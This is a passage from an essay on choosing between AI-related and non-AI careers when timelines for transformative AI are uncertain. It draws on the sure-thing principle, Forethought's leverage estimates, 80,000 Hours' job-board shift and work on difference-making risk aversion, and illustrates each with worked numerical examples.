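The break-even probability depends heavily on how much the person could achieve in AI. If someone with little aptitude for the work would achieve only 2 units in the other futures instead of 8, the break-even probability falls to 25 per cent. At a 40 per cent chance of a muddled future, the non-AI career would then win by 4 units to 2.8. If they would achieve nothing in AI in the other futures, the two careers would tie in those futures, and the non-AI career would win at any chance of a muddled future above zero.

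Planning only for a normal world is different from following Vaintrob and West's advice to count most projects' effects after a transformation as roughly zero. In their example, a powerful AI agent stages a global coup, which invalidates all the company pledges and policies that animal advocates have won. Someone who counts those pledges as worthless after a coup still includes the probability of the coup in the calculation, while someone who plans only for a normal world ignores it.

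### Work that changes which future arrives

The sure-thing principle also fails if the choice affects which future arrives. This problem doesn't arise in Savage's story, because buying a building is very unlikely to change who becomes president. Pearl describes a variation by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks buying the property would help the Democrat win. If he also thinks this candidate would be a disaster for the city, buying before the election could be a terrible idea, even though buying would be a good deal once the result is known, whoever has won.

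Pearl therefore restricts the principle to events that are equally probable whichever option the person takes. In his notation,

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g))

where f and g are the two options and B is the event. The "do" means that the person deliberately takes the option, as opposed to someone merely finding out that they took it.

People who work on AI safety, or campaign to slow AI down, are trying to change these probabilities. Suppose a medical researcher would save 100 lives in a muddled future and none in catastrophe or abundance. With a 40 per cent chance of a muddled future, her research would save 40 lives in expectation. Joining a campaign for a slowdown would save nobody if we already knew which future was coming, so research looks at least as good in every future. But if her part in the campaign would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, it would save about 800 people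 in expectation, as in the earlier example of the doctor. She might well be unable to cut the risk by that much, but if she asks only what would be useful in a muddled future, she won't consider the possibility.

A discussion of Kaufman's later post *AI Tweets* (2026) raised this problem. Kaufman wrote that most people should plan for one to three more years in which they could productively contribute, but shouldn't leave themselves destitute if it takes longer. He also suggested that anyone whose plan to improve the world would take more than three years to produce results should consider a different one. A reader replied that humanity would most likely survive only if a global pause halted AI. The reader therefore expected to be alive only in fairly normal futures, and thought those were the ones to plan for. The reader's partner, a doctoral student in mathematics education, hoped to help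 reform American teaching, and the reader thought this work could easily remain worthwhile.

This reasoning works fairly well for private decisions, since someone who will be dead in every other future has little reason to save for them. It works less well for deciding how to do good, because it takes for granted a pause that somebody has to bring about. The reader was spending their own time on that. Another participant in the *AI Tweets* discussion asked whether the doctorate had anywhere near the expected value of making a pause more likely in the next couple of years. The reader largely agreed that it didn't, but said that their partner, like most people, was not strictly trying to maximise expected value, and that this was fine.

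Another reply was that a long pause would give people time to do such work later, so there is often no good reason to do it now. That seems right for projects that could start just as well in 2032, but delaying slow work leaves less time to benefit from it. Suppose a pause lasts until 2060 and a plant breeder needs 15 years to develop a new crop. Starting in 2027 would give farmers 18 years of harvests before the pause ended, and starting in 2032 would give them 13.

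### Which timelines give AI work the most leverage

People who work on AI itself have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. Many argue that they should concentrate on early dates because they would have more leverage there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, sets aside how likely each date is and examines only the leverage. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

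- **2027:** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Progress afterwards is fast, and most governments and industries have hardly adapted.
- **2035:** The United States is probably still ahead, but China may have overtaken it. Today's AI has had a decade to spread through society, and progress after automation is probably slower.
- **2045:** The United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower still, so people might be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour before superintelligence arrives.

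Taylor and MacAskill divide the good that people can do into two kinds. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely:

takeover impact = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power:

trajectory impact = increase in value × probability of avoiding a takeover

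Both formulas multiply a person's own contribution by something that depends mainly on other people. Preventing an AI takeover does less good if a dictator then rules the world, and a plan for preventing dictatorship is useless if AI takes over first.

To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, the two researchers multiplied the probabilities of avoiding several ways in which it could still go badly. These included extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes such as wars and pandemics, and power going to people whose values were not good enough. For 2027, Taylor's figures were

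0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

and for 2035 they gave about 0.27. MacAskill's totals were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068. Both sets of figures imply that the future is worth roughly 30 to 50 per cent more on the medium timeline than on the short one. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

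Both gave 2045 the lowest value, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. According to the note, the future is worth 55 to 90 per cent more on the medium timeline than on the long one. The upper figure seems too high, because Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent.

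Taylor and MacAskill describe many of these numbers as guesses, and say that if they had made the estimates on a different day, short timelines might have come out best. Their estimates for the same year differ by a factor of almost five, so a difference of 30 per cent between years is weak evidence. They consider the formula more important than the numbers. Their conclusions depend on the kind of work:

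| Kind of work | Timeline with the most leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing takeover risk, for experienced people who can start now | Short | Few other people would be ready in time |
| Funding the reduction of takeover risk | Medium, about 2035 | Funders have time to spend large sums well |
| Improving the future if there is no takeover | Long, about 2045 | Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover |

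They make the last recommendation tentatively because they don't know whether people could improve the future more on a long timeline or a short one.

### Hedging across timelines

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick the timeline one prefers. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. It would be irresponsible for the mayor to carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts find that outcome credible too.

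Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving early, because that is when people would be least prepared. Hedging here means putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more, but he thinks people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly and may even be betting on an early arrival.

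In an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Wiblin (2026), Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines tends to be more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected the advice that everyone work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He would prefer people to specialise, with some preparing for short timelines and others for long ones. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, similarly suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is.

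A commenter on Ord's essay accepted many of his points but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on its risks, and the world will still be familiar enough to plan for. The danger would also be greater, so the commenter expected most AI safety work to achieve more. They gave AI a 25 per cent chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. They also expected preparations for early AI to remain useful if AI came late, and thought preparations for late AI would less often be useful if it came early.

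This disagrees with Forethought's analysis less than it might seem, because Taylor and MacAskill also advise experienced people who can start now to focus on short timelines. The main dispute is over how much effort should go into improving a future without a takeover, and whether that work has more leverage later. The reply's writer doubted both points but was very uncertain.

### What carries over to non-AI careers

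Most of the reasons for AI workers to favour short timelines don't apply to a nurse or a climate scientist. If AI arrives in 2028, fewer people will have prepared for it, but not necessarily fewer will have worked on malaria. A higher risk of AI takeover gives safety researchers more to reduce, but it makes a vaccination programme less valuable because it endangers the vaccinated children's later lives. Early AI mainly leaves non-AI work less time to produce benefits, so slow projects usually make the most difference if AI comes late.

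AI workers can also do short-timeline work now and leave some long-timeline work to do later if timelines turn out to be long. A malaria programme loses more by postponing its work, because later work can't save the children who die in the meantime.

Forethought's method is still useful outside AI, because people can use it to identify which other problems somebody has to solve before their own work can matter. A researcher might develop a cheap vaccine that prevents a thousand deaths a year, but most of its value could depend on governments continuing to fund clinics and on AI not causing a catastrophe. She should therefore consider both how likely those conditions are and how good the vaccine would be if they held.

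Ord's case for specialising also applies here, and it makes acting as if AI will come late more reasonable. Suppose a hundred animal advocates all think there is a 40 per cent chance of a muddled future. If they all install stunning machines, they may soon run out of slaughterhouses that will accept them. Some could do more good in expectation by spending ten years on food law, even though that work would probably help only in the muddled future. An advocate who works on food law can prepare for a world without transformative AI and still believe that such a world is less likely than not.

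Whether the next advocate should join her depends on what everyone else is planning for. Ord worries that people in AI safety are planning too heavily around early dates, but many funders in global health have assumed that the future will be much like the past. An extra person in global health might therefore do more good by preparing for an early transformation, such as by speeding up a project that would otherwise finish in 2036.

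### From "it matters most" to "it will happen"

People who build a plan around one future can come to expect that future. A climate scientist might begin by thinking, correctly, that her work matters most if AI stalls. After several years of writing grant applications on that basis, she may believe that AI will stall, and stop paying attention to evidence that it won't.

In 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, warned against a similar mistake. Some people wanted to act as if their unlikely schemes for saving the world would work, because everyone was doomed if they didn't. Yudkowsky replied that someone who plans around a comforting but unlikely assumption is no longer planning for the real world. He also thought that people rarely make only one such assumption. They assume away each new unwelcome fact for the same reason, usually without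 keeping count.

The probability of the future being planned for can shrink quickly as assumptions are added. Suppose the climate scientist assumes that AI will stall (40 per cent likely, in her view), that her funding will survive whatever caused the stall (60 per cent), and that no rival technology will make her own unnecessary (50 per cent). If these are independent, she is planning for a future with a probability of only 12 per cent.

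The warning applies less to someone who has good reasons to think a muddled future is the most likely one. A person who gives it a 70 per cent chance isn't relying on an unlikely outcome, but still needs to consider the other 30 per cent. The warning matters most for people who expect rapid change but choose their careers as if they didn't.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to Yudkowsky, defends planning for unlikely successes by comparing it to playing the card game Magic. A losing player knows she will lose in most of the ways the game could go, but she keeps looking for her "outs", the few ways she could still win, without deceiving herself about how likely they are. The response warns against assuming unlikely things because they are comforting, but concedes that playing to your outs carries a risk of doing so.

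The comparison works for Magic because one defeat usually counts the same as another. If the player will lose unless she draws a particular card, she gives up nothing by assuming she will draw it, and the assumption doesn't make the draw less likely. But futures in which a career fails are not all equally bad. If AI makes a climate scientist's work irrelevant, it still matters whether billions of people survive, and she might have been able to improve their chances by doing something else.

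Assuming that AI will stall can also lead to mistakes within a non-AI career. On the earlier figures for a 40-year career, someone who assumes a stall would accept ten years of training that doubles their usefulness. If the chance of transformation is really 10 per cent a year, training first would yield about 6.6 effective years, compared with 9.9 for starting work immediately.

People who work on AI can make the opposite mistake. A researcher whose safety technique would be useful only if AGI arrived by 2029 has a reason to want short timelines to be right, and may give too much weight to evidence for them.

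A bet can help keep a forecast separate from the plans that depend on it. In the *AI Tweets* discussion, Kaufman and a reader bet on whether fewer than half of Americans of core working age will have jobs in August 2029. If fewer than half do, the reader will give $75 to a charity Kaufman chooses. Otherwise, Kaufman will give $50 to one the reader chooses. Kaufman would break even if the chance of such low employment were 40 per cent, though he asked for these odds partly because nobody would pay if AI had caused extinction or collapse. The climate scientist could make a similar bet about AI progress. Or, before committing to her plan, she could write down how likely she thinks a stall is, then review the estimate each year.

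## Choosing between a non-AI career and work on AI

A career in global health or animal welfare could keep most of its value whatever happens with AI and still be the wrong choice for someone who would do more good by working on AI. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Clatterbuck and her co-author's article for Rethink Priorities. The reader agreed that AI left a lot of other work about as valuable as before, but considered this basically irrelevant.

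Clatterbuck and her co-author answered that, to keep the question manageable, they had looked only at undercutting, and that they doubted AI work outweighs other work in general. The reader replied that it would be enough if AI work almost always did, and asked whether they doubted this because they thought AI mattered less than people suppose or because they thought it made other work matter more. They thought there were probably cases of each. Some large projects on factory farming or climate change could have huge effects that AI would do little to bring about. And if AI was going to make some farming technology much crueller, a campaign to ban that technology would become more important. The reader expected few cases of the second kind, because a project that looks excellent when people ignore AI will not usually look even better when they take it into account.

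The reader who suggested a loss of 50 to 90 per cent pointed out that this could be enough to redirect people. If work against factory farming kept 30 per cent of its value, it might still be right to move a lot of money and staff to AI. Clatterbuck and her co-author accepted that AI could considerably reduce the value of many projects, but still rejected using a single discount for all of them.

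Suppose a campaigner's career would be worth 100 units of good without AI, but only 30 once she allows for AI's effects. She should switch to an AI job if it would be worth 200 units and stay if it would be worth only 10, whether or not AI undercuts her present work. Allowing for AI's effects changes her decision only if the AI job would be worth between 30 and 100 units.

So the first reader was right that showing other causes aren't useless doesn't settle how they compare with AI. Clatterbuck and her co-author showed that nobody can make that comparison for whole causes at once, but we can't tell from their examples how often the non-AI project would be the better choice. The answer depends mostly on what a particular person would achieve in each career, which neither side estimated.

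### The case for switching

80,000 Hours has become much firmer in recommending work on AI. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it thought that most of the very best careers now involved helping AGI go well, but not that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. Fifteen months later, its job board stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) describes the situation as "all-hands-on-deck".

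The job board's manager, who made the decision, thinks transformative AI could plausibly arrive within five years and is quite likely by 2040. With so little time, it seems relatively unlikely to go well by default, and few people are working on the problem. The manager also considers a plateau in AI progress very unlikely, and most futures where other jobs would become relatively more important depend on one.

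The board still lists junior posts in the same fields, though mainly because they teach skills that people could later use in AI work. It also kept its listings in biosecurity and nuclear security, since AI could make biological and nuclear risks worse. 80,000 Hours concedes that non-AI work is still much more tractable (effort produces results more reliably), but does not think this outweighs AI's urgency and importance. It admits that it could be wrong and links to other job boards for people who disagree. In September 2026, the menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the world's "core problems".

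Benjamin Todd made a broader case in his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks people wrongly picture AI work as technical research on alignment. Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI is closer to social science, and protection against engineered pandemics needs engineers and people who can build companies. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations about the staff they most lacked, many named managers, accountants and recruiters. Todd has seen many people make dramatic career changes within months, usually by the same steps:

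1. Take a crash course in the main problems, the organisations working on them and the views about timelines.
2. Pick a broad way to contribute, such as operations, policy, communications or research.
3. Talk to people in the field, and ask what would put you in the best position to get a particular job in three months' time.
4. Apply widely, including for fellowships, which last from three months to two years.
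5. Use any spare time to produce a piece of real work that employers can look at.

Todd acknowledges that many of the jobs are very competitive. He advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, perhaps in government, a start-up or another cause.

Even a small chance of getting an AI job can justify trying for one. Suppose a manager at a vaccination charity does 10 units of good a year, and taking three months off to prepare would mean losing 2.5 units. If an AI job would let her do 15 units a year for five years, she would do 25 more than if she stayed. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if her chance of getting the job is above 10 per cent, assuming she could return to the charity if she failed. The charity would lose less of her work if she prepared in the evenings.

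### Reasons to stay

The job board's manager, Conor Barnes, expects fit to matter less than people think, because every field needs operations, strategy and communications. That seems right for an accountant, but much less convincing for a mosquito biologist, most of whose expertise would be useless at an AI policy institute. Barnes has also explained that applicants with excellent credentials often lose out because the roles need a lot of background knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism. If so, fit depends partly on the cause, at least until an applicant has learned it.

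Seniority is harder to carry into a new field than skill. Todd suggests that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or 100 times more able to help with AI than a new graduate. A health official with ten years' experience may have a similar advantage in health, and would give up much of it by leaving the field.

Fit can also develop, even in someone who starts with little interest in AI. Todd describes Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in the philosophy of mind. She tried evidence-based policy, then moved into AI ethics, and eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She now finds the work very interesting. However, people who tried AI work and disliked it are less likely to appear in a careers book.

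A person might fit an AI job well and still add little by taking it. If she would do 100 units of good in the job and the next-best applicant would do 90, hiring her adds only 10, plus whatever good the other applicant does elsewhere. The gain is more likely to be small when there is competition for the job. Barnes adds that an organisation may need more people working on its problem but not have enough managers to take them on. The same reasoning applies to her present job, though, so if she works for a charity that could easily replace her, little good would be lost by her leaving.

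AI work could even do harm. Clatterbuck and her co-author note that people worried about AI risk have founded and funded much of the work that made AI more capable, and may have brought the danger closer. They argue that if the AI transition is as unpredictable as the people predicting it claim, anyone who doubts the long-run effects of a malaria programme should be just as doubtful about the effects of AI research. A project with a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm is worth only a fifth as much as one that is certain to help. This is a serious worry about research that makes AI more useful as well as safer, but a much weaker reason to avoid work such as stockpiling protective equipment against an engineered pandemic.

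Some non-AI work may help the transition go well. For example, animal advocates could influence what AI companies' staff and customers want AI to value, before those values become hard to change. More speculatively, Clatterbuck and her co-author suggest that progress on climate change could ease tensions between countries that need to cooperate on AI. They don't claim that such work is the best way to make AI go well, and the climate example depends on several uncertain steps. A climate scientist who concludes that her current job is the best way to reduce AI risk has reason to doubt that conclusion, because it is convenient for her.

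The animal example is stronger, but it partly depends on what counts as AI work. 80,000 Hours still wants to promote roles that deal with AI's effects on animals, so an animal advocate might be able to do what both sides recommend by changing projects instead of fields.

### A grantmaker's dilemma

Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, wrote about this choice in August 2026. He gave transformative AI at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving within one to six years, and said his colleagues outside AI were not acting as if they believed it. He wanted them to change their grants, read about AI regularly, use AI agents to do perhaps ten times as much background research, and get to know people who work on AI. He thought a moment might come, like March 2020 in the Covid pandemic, when everyone in effective altruism needed to drop what they were doing and help, and that people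 who had prepared would have less catching up to do.

All of this advice was for grantmakers who did not plan to move into AI safety within the next 6 to 12 months. A commenter called Dicentra found that odd and asked why someone who had become convinced that transformative AI was close would not consider changing fields.

Conrad agreed, and said he had been thinking about it for months. He still doubted that many grantmakers in health or animal welfare would move to AI work. They had an advantage in the fields they knew, and an AI funder would arguably do better to hire someone with years of experience at an AI non-profit. He also mentioned personal identity and organisational reasons. He wondered whether his advice, even if it was an improvement, was still a form of denial.

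Conrad's answer only compared grantmaking in one field with grantmaking in another. A further reply pointed out that a grantmaker who would be mediocre at funding AI safety might be very good at running an AI organisation or talking to politicians. The reply added that people who raise money for other causes might even draw funders away from AI. That depends on where the money would otherwise go, since a donor who cares only about animals may never have considered AI safety.

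Whether Conrad's advice is good depends on whether the person can switch to AI work. Suppose a grantmaker would do 10 units of good by carrying on as before, 15 by following his advice, and 25 in an AI job. If she can't get the AI job, 15 is the best she can do, and Conrad has helped her find it. If she has an offer, following his advice would still be better than carrying on as before, but she would do more good by taking the job.

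The reasons Conrad gives for staying in a non-AI career also differ in how firmly they rule out AI work. Someone who has applied for 30 AI jobs without success has evidence that her options are limited, as does someone whose visa ties her to her employer. Someone who thinks of herself as an animal person may be able to change her mind, though if AI work would make her miserable, she might do it badly or soon leave. Conrad's colleagues could follow his advice while also applying for AI jobs, which would show them whether they have to stay.

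Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that moving to AI full time is "fantastic" but that most people can't do it. He thinks the public could have more influence than AI companies do, because large majorities in several countries want more careful development and politicians fear blame for a disaster. But voters don't yet treat the issue as extremely important, and people in non-AI careers, such as nurses, can help change that without leaving their jobs.

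Someone who is excellent at malaria work but has no AI skills can also donate to AI work. Todd has noticed that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem donate to the Against Malaria Foundation instead. He thinks it makes sense to work on one problem and donate to another only if money and staff differ extremely in how much they achieve. Hers may be such a case. METR told him that it had about 30 amazing projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter, and her donation could help it hire people to do work she couldn't do herself.

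### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

Some people prefer global health because they want to know that they have helped someone. A doctor who treats malaria will almost certainly save lives, but an AI safety researcher will almost certainly not be the reason humanity survives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explained that humanity either will or won't go extinct early, and the chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome is minuscule. Anyone who wants to be certain of making a difference should therefore avoid working to prevent extinction.

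*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this attitude difference-making risk aversion. Ordinary risk aversion leads people to prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. A person with this attitude similarly prefers to be certain of doing some good themselves than to gamble on doing more or less. This attitude doesn't favour every non-AI career, since a plant breeder whose crop takes 15 years to develop may also achieve nothing.

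The objection is that such a person can choose what is worse for everyone else. In a simplified version of the philosophers' example, a coin toss decides how many people would survive a disaster without help, and someone has to choose between two kinds of work:

| Choice | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Safe work | 20 | 10 |
| Risky work | 10 | 21 |

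The safe work saves ten people whether the coin lands heads or tails. The risky work saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails, so someone sufficiently averse to making no difference will choose the safe work. But ten other people survive anyway on heads, and none do on tails. The total number of survivors is therefore equally likely to be 10 or 20 with the safe work, and equally likely to be 10 or 21 with the risky work. Anyone who cares only about how many people live will prefer the risky work.

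Greaves and colleagues conclude that this preference can't come from pure benevolence, because it puts the agent's own record above the outcome. They don't call it immoral, and suggest that it may express a wish for a meaningful life. That seems a reasonable thing to want from a career, though it is different from wanting as many people as possible to survive.

The example works because the risky option helps only when things would otherwise go badly. A real choice between treating malaria and researching AI safety may not fit this pattern, so a doctor who prefers medicine isn't necessarily making the same mistake. She may also distrust the estimates. If someone tells her that her research would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, she can reasonably ask how anyone knows it wouldn't be 1 in 10 billion. She could doubt the expected value in this way without caring at all about her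 own record.

However, she shouldn't dismiss the danger just because her own chance of preventing it is tiny. The chance of catastrophe might be 10 per cent even if her chance of averting it is one in a million.

Wanting to be sure of making a difference causes more trouble when many people share the attitude. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and the two are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both people want to be sure of making a difference, they choose the safe projects, which together save four lives but do some harm. The two risky projects would together have saved four lives without any harm.

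AI safety could suffer from a similar problem. Suppose 10,000 people could together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each would reduce the risk by one in a million on average, which would save about 8,000 of the people alive today in expectation. If all 10,000 left for work with more certain results, the whole reduction would be lost.

### One person's choice and the community's

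A community can want most of its members to work on AI without wanting all of them to. Early recruits to a field usually take the most useful work, so each extra person adds less. Suppose 100 equally able people divide themselves between AI and health, and the good they do is

total good = 100√n + 50√m

where n people work on AI and m on health. With equal numbers in each, an extra person does about twice as much good in AI.

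| People in AI | People in health | Total good | Added by one more person in AI | Added by one more person in health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1,061 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,118 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 95 | 5 | 1,086 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 50 |

The best division is 80 percent of people working on AI and 20 percent on health. Someone choosing between the two should therefore consider how many people already work on each, as well as which is more important. She should choose AI if the current split is 50 to 50, but health if 95 percent already work on AI.

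The numbers are invented, and the real division is hard to measure. 80,000 Hours reports that since its 2025 shift, about 88 per cent of its job board's users have clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, and 8 per cent only or mostly on other roles. But these people use a site that promotes AI careers. Worldwide, far more people work in health than on AI safety, and most health workers will never see the site's advice.

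Clatterbuck and her co-author worry that if people stop work on other causes until AI's effects are clear, those fields will lose expertise and money that they cannot quickly regain. The danger seems greatest in small fields. Global health would still have ministries, hospitals and medical schools if every effective altruist left it. But if most professional advocates for farmed fish moved to AI safety, there might be nobody who knew how to negotiate with fish farms if AI progress then stalled, or how to advise a government on fish welfare if AI kept advancing.

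Uncertainty about values is another reason for a community to spread its effort. Comparing a chicken's suffering with the survival of future generations involves philosophical judgments that nobody can settle by experiment. 80,000 Hours cites Marcus Davis's arguments of this kind as a reasonable basis for thinking non-AI jobs could be just as valuable.

The job board's policy is advice to a whole audience, and 80,000 Hours accepts that any fixed standard for listing jobs will exclude the best option for some people. Its recommendation could be wrong for a particular epidemiologist even if it is right for most readers.

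If some people should stay in non-AI careers, they may be better at AI work than some of those who leave. Suppose a malaria specialist would do 10 units of good in health and 12 in AI, while a new graduate would do 3 in health and 11 in AI. Each would do more good in AI. But if one of them has to keep a malaria programme running, it should be the specialist, because together they would then do 21 units of good, compared with 15 if the graduate ran it. This depends on the graduate going into AI. If the graduate becomes a banker instead and somebody else could run the programme equally well, the specialist should move to AI.
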